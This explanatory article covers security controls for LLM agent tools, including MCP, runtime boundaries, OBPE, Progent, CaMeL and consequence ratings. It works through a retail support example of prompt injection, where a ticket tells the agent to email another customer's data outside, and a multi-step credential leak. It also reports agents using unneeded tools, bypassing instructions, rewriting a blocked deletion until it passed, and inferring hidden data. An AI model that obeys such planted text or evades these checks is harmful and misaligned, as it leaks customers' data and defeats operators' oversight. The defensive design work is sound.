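# Security controls for the tools of LLM agents: runtime boundaries, consequence ratings and the cost of protecting many tools

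## Agents, tools and the moment a call takes effect

A language-model agent is software that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop and lets it choose and call tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description and typed arguments, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or runs a program. The model itself only produces text. The agent's *effects*, meaning anything it changes or discloses in the world, come about through tool calls, so much of the work on securing agents concerns the tools.

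Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrid software, part conventional program and part AI model. Programmers fix a conventional program's sequence of actions in advance, whereas an agent can work out its own from the task and whatever it reads along the way. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) therefore observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with write access to a database.

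### An example platform

Suppose a retailer runs its customer support on a *platform*, a shared system that offers tools to many agents. The agents read customers' messages, look up orders, answer questions and pay refunds, and they have eight tools.

| Tool | Arguments | What one call does |
|---|---|---|
| `search_kb` | search words | Returns help articles from the company's public knowledge base |
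| `read_ticket` | ticket number | Returns a customer's message, which anyone can submit through a web form |
| `read_customer_record` | customer number | Returns a name, address, contact details and order history |
| `draft_reply` | ticket number, text | Saves a reply for a member of staff to edit and send |
| `send_email` | address, subject, text | Sends an email to any address at once |
| `share_file` | file, recipient | Gives someone outside the company access to a stored file |
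| `issue_refund` | order number, amount | Pays money back to a customer |
| `run_sql` | a command | Runs any command in SQL, the standard database language, on the company's database |

### One call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic made popular from November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), and in July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's *Architecture* (2026) defines the *host* as the application that runs the model and a *server* as a program that offers tools. The host keeps a separate connector, called a *client*, for each server.

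Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order, and an agent picks up her ticket. The host has already asked each server for its tools and received their names, descriptions and argument types. It puts these into the model's *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

The model then proposes a call by outputting a short structured text that names `read_ticket` and gives the ticket number. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.

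Next the host dispatches the call by having the client send the server a message with the same tool name and arguments. The server runs the tool with a credential (a password, key or access token) that the database, mail system or payment processor will accept. This credential determines what the call can do far more than the wording of the request does. It may belong to the person who started the task or to the whole organisation.

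The result goes back to the host, which adds it to the context. The model then reads it and proposes another call. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating state, repeated until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. For the double charge, the calls might be `read_ticket`, `read_customer_record`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, in that order. The money moves in the third cycle, when the payment processor accepts the server's request.

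A tool call is only a message until the tool runs, so it is easy to stop before then. Afterwards, someone has to recover a mistaken payment, and a sent email cannot be recalled. A *runtime boundary* is a checkpoint outside the model that every tool call must pass before the tool runs. It can allow, narrow, hold or refuse the call.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them automatically (*Tools*, 2026). The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call (it uses "SHOULD" rather than "MUST"). The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation, which states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

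The architecture also splits up the information needed to check a call. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the information necessary for its job. The server that runs `issue_refund` therefore receives an order number and an amount, but not the conversation that could show whether the customer asked for the money or where the number came from. Since the July 2026 version, a gateway between the host and servers is another possible place to check calls, because the tool's name now travels in the header of each web request. The gateway can read the name there and decide whether to let the request through. The refund amount stays in the body of the message unless the server's developer marks that argument to be copied into a header too.

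### Text that the model mistakes for instructions

The customer's ticket could contain a second paragraph that asks any AI system handling the message to look up another customer and email that person's details to an outside address. `read_ticket` returns this paragraph with the rest of the ticket, and the host adds it to the context alongside the company's instructions. If the model acts on it, its next two proposals are well-formed calls to `read_customer_record` and `send_email`.

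This is *prompt injection*, in which the model mistakes text in material the agent reads for instructions. Kim and colleagues call this variety indirect because the attacker plants text where the agent will find it and never talks to the agent. It differs from jailbreaking, which, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the word, usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injected request need not violate any policy, since it may only ask the agent to send an email, which is the intended use of `send_email`.

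The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database the command and the user's data separately, so the database can never read the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models can't be protected in the same way. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text make attacks harder, but in his view they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and a complete fix may never come.

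That argument rests on how the models work, so better training could make successful injections rare without refuting it. But even rare successes matter for a tool that pays out money, since an attacker can rephrase and try again. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran an experiment at Microsoft in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read files with planted instructions. The agent followed them in nine out of ten runs, and in five out of ten once he filtered the content. Ten runs of one scenario on one model are weak evidence of how often this happens in deployed agents, but they are an example of a filter that reduced successful attacks without stopping them.

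### Borrowed authority

Injection would matter much less if the agent had no more authority than the stranger who wrote the ticket. It usually has more, which creates a problem that predates language models.

*The Confused Deputy*, by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy wrote that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that both names a file and authorises its holder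 to write to it. A user would give the compiler the token for an output file, and could not direct output to the billing file without holding the token for that file.

An agent is in the compiler's position because the customer supplies the text of the request and the platform supplies the credential. If `read_customer_record` runs under a credential that covers every customer, it will return any customer's record, no matter whose ticket prompted the call. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe a more damaging hypothetical case, in which a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.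 The NSA reports similarly excessive access in real MCP deployments.

David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it cannot be repaired the way Hardy could repair his compiler. For design, he concludes that the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He endorses a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

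On the support platform, the rule is easy to apply to `run_sql` and to other people's records, since customers may not access either. It works badly for `issue_refund`, because customers may not issue their own refunds, but issuing refunds in response to tickets is a large part of the agent's job. Applied strictly, the rule bars any agent that has read a ticket from using the tool. A looser reading lets the agent propose a refund and leaves the decision to a person or program that the ticket cannot influence.

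### Mistakes with no attacker

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Goel's threat model covers agents that are "benign but fallible", and one of his scenarios involved no attacker. The task needed only file reading and writing, but the agent also had a command shell, which can run any program, and used it in four runs out of ten. When he removed the shell from the permitted tools, the unsafe runs stopped. The number of runs in which the agent finished the task fell from seven to six, a difference too small to interpret.

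The retailer's agent might also call `run_sql` when `read_customer_record` would do, and change every customer's row because its command left out the condition that selects one. Or it might pass an amount in cents to `issue_refund`, which expects dollars, and turn a $48 refund into $4,800. Screening tickets for malicious text would not catch either mistake.

### Three principles from 1975

The standard answers come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on controlling access to stored information. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. Three of them apply most directly to tool calls.

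*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly by the damage that an accident or error can do, so it applies to agents that make mistakes as well as to agents under attack. For the retailer, it means asking whether support work needs `run_sql` at all. If it does, the tool can run under a credential that can only read the orders table.

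*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but is risky, because authority can change in between. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe this failure in a support system much like the retailer's. The agent relies on authorisation decisions cached at start-up, so when an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the stale permissions give access to account management and then to billing and refunds. For `issue_refund`, complete mediation means checking the order, the amount and the customer on every call.

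*Fail-safe defaults* means basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". Suppose one of the retailer's servers adds a ninth tool, `delete_account`. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the NSA warns that a server users already trust can often change what it does without fresh approval. A platform with a list of forbidden tools would let the new tool through, while one with a list of permitted tools would refuse it until somebody added it. Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice because users soon complain that they can't use the tool, whereas a tool missing from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until someone abuses it.

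### A rule in the prompt is a request

Many operators would start with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host places in the context ahead of the user's request. The retailer could write there that the agent must never refund more than $100 without a supervisor's approval. The model will probably comply most of the time, but it reads the rule as text in the same context as the ticket, so a persuasive ticket can lead it to break the rule. The model may also break the rule without an attacker, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. If the model proposes a $480 refund, the payment server receives an ordinary request with a valid credential, and the rule can't block it.

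Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar confusion about the computers of their day, many of which had features to prevent mistakes but no real protection. They wrote that such features might be enough to make any breach a deliberate act, but that it would be wrong to claim they provided security. Much the same is true of prompt rules, which reduce honest errors but are not a security control. The rules take almost no effort to write, so the retailer should include them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated before anything executes it, because it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

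A boundary for the $100 rule would be a few lines of ordinary code, placed between the model and the payment processor, that compare the amount with the limit and hold the call if the amount is higher. The wording of the ticket cannot change this check. The protection is narrow, since the code would still allow a $99 refund to the wrong person, or ten such refunds.

### How likely, and how bad

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. For tools, it helps to consider impact separately. How likely a tool is to be misused depends on who can put text into the agent's context, how well the model resists attacks, and how often the agent calls the tool. A new model or a new attack can change that likelihood suddenly. The harm that misuse could do depends mostly on the tool and its credential, and stays the same until someone changes one of them. A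 *consequence rating* is a grade for that harm alone.

On the retailer's platform, how often an agent uses a tool doesn't indicate how much damage a call can do. An agent may call `search_kb` on every ticket, but the worst call returns a public article from the website. It may need `run_sql` only once a month, but one bad command could erase every customer's order history. A tool's *blast radius* is how far the damage from one bad call can spread, and for `run_sql` it is the whole database.

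Some tools are hard to rate on their own. `read_customer_record` discloses nothing to outsiders unless the agent also has `send_email` or `share_file`, and the safety of `draft_reply` depends largely on the member of staff who sends the draft. MCP lets servers attach labels that describe a tool's behaviour, but the retailer can't simply rely on them, because clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

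The retailer's engineers have to decide where to put the boundary on the path from a proposed call to its effect, because the host, the gateway and the server each have access to a different part of the call. They also have to decide how to rate eight tools whose worst cases range from a wasted search to a lost database. Because each control takes engineering time to build and maintain, they have to choose which tools to protect first.

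## How a runtime boundary is designed and what it can guarantee

An engineer can put a check to stop bad calls on the retailer's platform in any of five places. The choice determines what information the check has and which routes a bad call can still take around it.

| Place | What a check there can work with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Names and descriptions, before any call | A call by name to a tool that is not on the list |
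| Proposed call | The tool's name, its arguments and the calling agent | Whatever the tool's own code does once it starts |
| Running process | Files, programs and network connections | Misuse of a connection that the tool needs |
| Returned data | The whole result, before the model reads it | Effects that have already happened |
| Backend credential | Every request, by any route | Valid requests that are no part of the task |

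### Where a check can sit

Leaving a tool off the list takes the least effort of these measures and is the easiest to mistake for protection. The list shows the model which tools exist, but a server may still run a tool that it did not list. The MCP server mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents administer Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines. Its settings offered operators a read-only mode and a list of allowed tools, but the server applied them only when a client requested the list of tools, not when the client called one. In the proof of concept in CIRCL's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), a direct call to `kubectl_delete` deleted a test workload even though the tool was not listed. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), the public record of the flaw, calls the access control "effectively cosmetic". Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw by running the same filter at the start of every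 call.

Showing the model a short list of tools is still useful, because a model that is not shown `run_sql` will seldom generate a call to it, but calls still need a separate check. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed security extension to MCP, the host keeps its own closed list of permitted tools for each server and checks every call against it, whatever the server advertised.

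Ordinary code can check a proposed call by comparing the tool's name and typed arguments with a rule. Checking the argument types isn't enough, because it establishes only that the call is well formed (*The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026). A type check on the address field of `send_email` accepts any valid address, whether or not the retailer may send this customer's data there.

Such a check can also inspect only the tool call itself. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing `git commit`, the command that records changes to source code, and runs the script later. The later tool call names only the script, so a rule against committing untested code finds no match. ActPlane puts the rule in the operating system's kernel, which can kill any `git commit` process unless the tests have run and passed, whichever program started it. But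 the kernel works with files, programs and network connections. A kernel rule could stop the retailer's mail tool from contacting an unknown server, but it could not restrict which addresses the tool emails, because every email leaves through the same permitted server. Rules that match a command's name also miss substitutes, so an agent with a custom Git client would escape the `git commit` rule, although its file and network activity would still be visible to the kernel.

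Filtering the data a tool returns protects the model's context. If the filter removes a home address, the model cannot include it in a later email, and if it removes a field containing a hidden instruction, that instruction cannot mislead the agent. But the filter acts after the tool has run, so it cannot stop an action such as a refund.

The database or payment processor checks the backend credential on every request, including requests from a script that bypasses the host. But the credential usually stays the same whoever prompted the request, as with the authority of Hardy's compiler.

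Designers can't always choose what a runtime boundary does, because the agent host can limit it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attached one set of checks to three existing hosts. At the point where its code connected to one of them, OpenCode, the code could record a proposed call but could not stop it.

### OBPE: a boundary around the whole exchange

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) is a detailed recent design that combines several of these places. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda describe it in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). "Out-of-band" means that the rules and decisions travel on a channel that the model can neither read nor write. In their threat model, the agent is untrusted and may propose any call, whether because of an attack, a mistake or an overzealous attempt to finish the task. The guarantees don't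 depend on knowing which. The platform, the boundary itself, the backend and whoever writes the data policy are trusted.

The platform first attaches the agent's registered identity to each call, outside the arguments that the model writes. If the model wrote the identity, an agent with tight rules could use the identity of one with loose rules, or one with no rules of its own.

Next, a *connector* translates the call into terms that a policy can refer to: the actor, the action, the resource, and the records and fields it touches. Someone has to write a connector for each backend because tools rarely describe their results in enough detail. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. If the connector doesn't map an operation or field, no rule can apply to it, so the boundary has to refuse the operation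 or leave it to another control.

Two policies then apply. The *owner policy* comes from the party responsible for the data and sets the ceiling, meaning the most that any agent may do. The *agent policy* belongs to one registered agent and can only narrow that ceiling. Both use Cedar, a language for writing authorisation rules. Every call starts out denied. A matching owner rule can make it eligible, after which either policy can tighten the result again. The outcome is one of three:

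- *Permit*: the call goes ahead, possibly in a narrower form.
- *Defer*: the boundary stores the call, sends nothing to the backend and waits for a decision from outside the agent. If none comes before a deadline, the call expires into a denial.
- *Deny*: nothing happens, and the agent receives a failure without a reason.

The boundary can also change a call that it permits. Before sending the call, it can add a filter to a query, lower the number of records the call may return, or restrict the values the call writes. When the response comes back, the boundary drops records that the policies exclude, then removes fields, then masks matching text such as passwords, and finally cleans other parts of the response, such as counts and error messages, that can leak information. Record filtering has to come before field removal because a filter may need a field that the model must never receive.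 For example, a rule that keeps only customer 118's orders needs the customer number.

### One email and one database command

Suppose the agent is working on the ticket about the double charge, and the injected paragraph leads it to propose a `send_email` call that would send another customer's details to an outside address. The retailer's owner policy lets support agents send email but defers any message whose recipient is not the address on file for the ticket's customer. This agent's own policy forbids such messages.

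The platform labels the call with the agent's identity. The connector produces an action (send), a resource (an outgoing message) and three fields (recipient, subject and text). The boundary looks up the address on file in the retailer's records, which the ticket cannot alter, and the recipient's address differs from it. The owner policy yields "defer" and the agent policy yields "deny". The boundary takes the stricter result, so no email leaves. Without the agent's own rule, or with an agent policy that permitted everything, the message would have waited for a supervisor, because the agent policy cannot loosen the owner's result.

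Suppose the agent writes to the right customer but pastes a stranger's home address into the text. The recipient rule allows the message. OBPE can drop a field from a write only if omitting it leaves the stored value unchanged. An email has no stored value, so the boundary must either send the text as written or refuse the call. It also can't reliably find a secret in free text. It is better for the boundary to remove the address earlier, when `read_customer_record` returns its result.

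If a supervisor approves a deferred message, the approval covers exactly the stored call. She can't edit it, and the agent can't change the recipient afterwards. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released only holds calls. Their production system sends approved calls, but their evidence does not cover that system.

`run_sql` is harder. Suppose the agent asks for every order that is late or lost:

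`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE status = 'late' OR status = 'lost'`

The owner policy lets support agents read the order number, status, amount and delivery address of at most 100 orders at a time. The agent policy allows only customer 118's orders, 20 at a time, without the delivery address. Combining the policies means applying both policies' filters, taking the lower limit and keeping only the fields that both allow. The agent should get up to 20 of customer 118's late or lost orders, without addresses.

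A connector can combine the filters incorrectly. If the agent asks for late or lost orders and the connector adds `AND customer = 118` to the end of the command, the query returns everybody's late orders and customer 118's lost ones, because SQL applies AND before OR. The connector must first put brackets around the agent's condition. OBPE requires a connector that cannot ensure the filters are combined correctly to refuse the call before it reaches the database. After the query runs, the boundary counts the records itself, in case the database ignored the limit.

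Simple reads can pass this test. For a tool that runs any SQL command, including nested queries, several commands at once or a `DELETE`, the connector would need to interpret the database's SQL dialect thoroughly, and in practice it would often have to refuse the command to be safe. The retailer would probably do better to replace `run_sql` with a narrower tool, such as `find_orders`, that takes a customer number and a status.

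### What the proofs establish

Millstone and colleagues prove that the outcome does not depend on the order in which the boundary collects the matching rules, and that an agent policy cannot give an agent more than the owner policy alone would.

Both depend on an operation called a *meet*, which keeps only what every restriction allows. For filters the meet is a logical AND, for limits it is the smaller number, for lists of fields it is the overlap, and for outcomes it is the stricter one. Changing the order of the rules or applying one twice doesn't change the result. For example, limits of 100 and 20 give 20 in either order. Order can matter for text masks, because replacing one pattern can create or remove a match for another, so the boundary always applies them in a fixed sequence.

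The ceiling follows from the same operation. Let M(D) be the meet of a set of restrictions D, let r be a new restriction, and read ≤ as "admits no more than". Then

M(D ∪ {r}) = M(D) ∧ r ≤ M(D)

An agent policy can only add restrictions of this kind. It can't supply the owner rule that makes a call eligible, so the owner policy alone would allow any call that the two policies allow together. This result does not apply to a new permit in the owner policy, which is supposed to widen access.

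The proofs hold under five conditions, which amount to a list of things that the retailer's engineers must build correctly:

- The platform binds identity outside the arguments, every call and response passes through the boundary, and the connector exposes every field that the rules need.
- A call with no matching owner permit fails, and the policies and other inputs stay fixed while the boundary decides.
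- Joined queries really admit only what both conditions admit.
- The boundary drops or limits a written value only where the connector's description of the backend marks that as safe.
- Outside information comes from a trusted source and stays fixed during the decision, and the backend receives nothing from a deferred call until somebody approves exactly that call.

These conditions can fail in ordinary ways. In the team's own benchmark, the mock backend sometimes mishandled the joined queries, and in 65 trials it applied a broader filter than the policy required. The query condition did not hold in those trials, although the mathematics was correct.

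OBPE's theorems concern a model of the boundary, and tests connect the model to the running code. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, close more of that gap by writing the checker in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. They prove that the code allows a call exactly when a separate mathematical definition of the policy does:

allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no check ended in an error

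Suppose a rule allows a refund if no earlier refund exists for the order. If the lookup fails and returns nothing, a checker that treats the empty result as proof that no refund exists would allow the payment. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and refuses. Its guarantee holds only if the facts it receives match the real state of the backend, every consequential call passes through it, and the policy that people reviewed is the right one.

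### Rules on arguments

OBPE's policies stay the same from task to task, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fits its rules to each task. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "allow `send_email` when the address is the one on file". The checker applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that matches neither.

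Writing a policy by hand for every request is impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Relying on this model alone would be risky because it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so Progent passes each revision to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P) for the revised policy P′. A revision that allows no new calls takes effect immediately, and any other needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

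In the running example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted on the chat service Slack, so the next policy adds three tools, and somebody has to approve the expansion. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the drafting model follows this request and adds `send_email`, the solver flags another expansion.

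The solver can detect that permissions grew, but not why. The genuine request and the injected one both arrive in the text of an email, so the protection depends on whoever approves expansions and is lost if they accept everything.

Progent also has generic policies that apply to every task, but they combine with the task policy differently from OBPE's two tiers. A generic rule that explicitly allows or forbids a call is final, and the task policy decides only calls that match no generic rule. A task policy can therefore allow calls the generic policy doesn't mention, but it can't revoke permissions the generic policy grants. In OBPE, the other tier can revoke permissions the agent policy grants but can't add any. This makes OBPE safer for the retailer's permanent limits, since nobody has to anticipate and forbid each dangerous call in advance. Progent makes it easier to give a new task the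 tools it needs.

The designs also differ in what they tell an agent after a refusal. Progent returns the reason so that the agent can try something else, and LeanGuard returns the failed rule with a hint. Millstone and colleagues return no explanation, because a reason can reveal that protected data exists. A reason helps an honest agent finish its work, but it also shows a manipulated agent which argument to change. On the retailer's platform, telling the agent that a refund needs approval seems harmless, but telling it that a record exists and is off limits may not be.

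### Separating the plan from the data

Argument rules compare a value with a known good one, but they can't establish where the value came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to address that problem. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as the ticket and extracts particular values from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.

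Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the duplicate charge in a ticket. The privileged model writes a program that reads the ticket, has the quarantined model extract the order number, issues the refund and emails the customer. The injected paragraph in the ticket reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return the wrong order number, but it can't add a call that looks up somebody else's record.

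To deal with the wrong order number, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, using the word more loosely than Hardy did for his tokens. Before each call, a policy function receives the arguments with their labels. For `issue_refund`, it could refuse the call if the order number came from the ticket and the order doesn't belong to the ticket's sender. Neither OBPE nor Progent carries this kind of label from one call to the next.

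The arrangement fits less well when the agent picks up tickets without being asked. There is then no specific trusted request, so the program has to cover every kind of ticket before any model with tools has read one. The program can branch on what the quarantined model reports, but this lets the ticket's author choose among the branches it already contains.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists further gaps. CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is honest. It also doesn't check the agent's final answer, so an instruction in a document, such as one to forward a file, can end up in the agent's summary, and a person may act on it. Information can also leak without being passed as a tool argument. For example, if a program fetches a web page as many times as the value of a secret number, anyone who can count the visits learns the number.

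### When every call is allowed and the sequence is not

A check that evaluates each call without any record of earlier ones can't allow two calls separately and forbid them in the same run. Suppose some of the retailer's tasks need `read_customer_record` and others need `share_file`. The check must allow both calls, so it also allows a run that reads a customer's record and then shares a file containing it. Writing a separate policy for each task, as Progent does, helps when a task needs only one of the tools, but not when it legitimately needs both.

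Attackers can exploit this deliberately. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that common defences mostly judge single calls, while the STAC attacks combine steps that are each benign into a violation. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent following a maintenance guide that tells it to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is the server's credential, and whoever controls that domain can read it.

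*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) has rules for combinations of tools. In its worked example, an agent has a database tool and a tool that updates projects on the code-sharing service GitHub. Both tools pass inspection before installation because neither one combines sensitive data with outside communication. At run time, the task permits both the database read and the GitHub update. ToolGuardian classes the read as a source of sensitive data and the update as an external sink, a place where data leaves. A further rule blocks the workflow when a sensitive source comes before an external sink, unless the policy lists that flow as an exception.

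The rule checks the order and category of tool calls but does not trace whether data moved between them. It would also block an agent that read the database and then posted an unrelated comment to GitHub. This is a major problem for the retailer, because refunds normally end with the agent reading a customer's record and then emailing the customer. The retailer would have to make an exception for this sequence, but without a condition on the recipient, the exception would also allow the email to the attacker. The sequence rule therefore works best alongside argument rules.

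A policy can instead specify the orders in which an agent may call tools for a task, as in *Sapien* (2026). A call goes through only if the calls so far, including the new one, could be the start of a permitted sequence. This extends Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default from single calls to whole runs. However, the retailer has to foresee every legitimate way of handling a ticket.

Nikolaou and colleagues call CaMeL's policies "temporally local" because each one runs at a single call, using only what is known then. CaMeL's whole program exists before any tool runs, so their extension can check it in advance. The extension translates the program into a map of its possible paths, and a model checker, a program that explores such maps exhaustively, tests them all. One rule requires that the agent never send money to a recipient, or in an amount, that came from untrusted content. A failed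 check produces an example of the bad path, which the privileged model can use to repair its program. The translation assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so the check catches violations in any round but also rejects some safe programs. CaMeL still performs the checks that depend on actual values at run time.

Rules that account for earlier calls can also catch ten $99 refunds that each pass a $100 limit. LeanGuard's policies can require that an event has, or has not, already happened for the same customer or order. To keep a retry from paying twice, LeanGuard records each call before the tool runs, so a refund counts even if its outcome is unknown. AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues, can cap the total amount that one authorisation covers and the number of times the agent may use it. OBPE's released prototype has no such rules.

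When a boundary relies on a running total of refunds, two refund calls that arrive at the same moment can both pass because both checks read a total of zero. OBPE's last condition therefore requires the boundary to make decisions that depend on past events one at a time, using a single record of those events. Tracing data is harder still. AGATE compares the text in outgoing calls with text the agent read earlier. In one test it blocked a permanent deletion in a simulated mailbox, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and the call went through.

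### What the guarantees leave out

None of these designs can establish that the policy is right. If the retailer's owner policy allows $1,000 refunds where the company meant $100, OBPE will enforce the $1,000 limit. Software that analyses Cedar rules can find conflicts, rules that never apply and policies that refuse everything, but it can't check the rules against the company's intention, which isn't written down anywhere. Ravindran and Deochake say of their own rules that "determinism is not the same as correctness". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment, finds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that even a good policy leaves room for abuse within its rules. For example, an attacker can trick an agent into preferring one product among several valid ones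 without breaking any rule.

Hiding a value from the model also doesn't stop an agent from working it out. In the tests by Millstone and colleagues, four answers contained a protected email address that the boundary had removed, because the agents rebuilt it from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent searched on a hidden email field and reported two matching records for one term, then one each for two personal names. The database had applied the search to the hidden values, so the counts revealed what they contained.

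*Noninterference*, a stronger property, would exclude such cases because changing the protected data would change nothing the agent can observe. Millstone and colleagues say that OBPE does not provide it. Forbidding every search on a hidden field would close the count leak, but it would also break legitimate filters, such as the rule that limits the agent to customer 118. Rounding counts, setting a minimum group size or limiting the number of queries might help, but the researchers tested none of these.

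Finally, the guarantees cover only calls that pass through the boundary. OBPE's released version handles complete web requests and responses. Streamed results need separate treatment, as do MCP's other channels, through which servers supply prompts and documents or ask the host's model for output. The agent's final reply to the customer is also outside these guarantees because it is not a tool call. A more dangerous gap arises when the agent has a second way to produce the same effect. If the retailer's agent also has a command shell that can read a file containing the database password, it can reach the database without calling `run_sql`, and no rule at the tool boundary will apply. The password has to stay behind the boundary, and the database should accept connections from the agent's machine only through that boundary.

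## How a tool is rated by the consequences of its misuse

A consequence rating gives a boundary a basis for treating `issue_refund` differently from `search_kb` when deciding whether to hold or refuse a call. It also helps the retailer's engineers decide where a boundary is worth building. Published schemes largely agree on which properties of a tool make its misuse harmful, but they differ in how they turn those properties into a grade. Some use arithmetic that can rank a harmless set of tools above a dangerous one.

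### What a rating measures

Six properties cover most of what the schemes look at.

| Property | Question for the rater | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effect? | Staff can delete a draft reply but cannot recall a sent email |
| Reach beyond the user | Who else sees or suffers the effect? | `share_file` opens a file to someone outside the company |
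| Data sensitivity | How much would disclosure hurt the people concerned? | A help article is public, but a customer record contains a home address |
| Gain of privilege | Does the call give anyone access they lacked? | `run_sql` could create a new database account, if its credential allows that |
| Money at stake | How much can one call move? | `issue_refund` accepts any amount |
| Cost of recovery | How much work would it take to put things right? | Restoring the orders table from a backup loses every order placed since |

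Few schemes use all six. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, a 2026 proposal for limiting which tools an agent can see, uses reversibility, visibility outside the system and the transfer of value. Schemes tend to treat cost of recovery as part of reversibility, which hides differences between recoverable actions. A deleted draft and a deleted orders table may both be recoverable, but restoring the draft takes a minute, while restoring the table could close the shop for a day.

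*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents notice risk, separates an action's direct harm from the conditions that scale it. Direct harm includes the amount of money moved or the data exposed, and the conditions include scope, the target's vulnerability, human oversight and reversibility. For the retailer, the arguments the model passes to a tool often determine the direct harm, but the platform sets most of the conditions, so engineers can often make a tool less dangerous without changing its purpose.

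If a tool's rating takes human oversight into account, the rating can later be used to justify removing that oversight. Suppose the retailer gives `issue_refund` a low rating because a supervisor approves every refund. A year later, somebody looking for approval steps to remove sees the low rating and removes this one. The rater should therefore rate the tool as if the control under discussion did not exist.

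### Three grades and four hints

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) has the simplest scheme. Developers rate each tool low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The rating triggers an automatic response, such as an extra check before a high-risk function runs or a handover to a person. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, until confidence in the agent grows.

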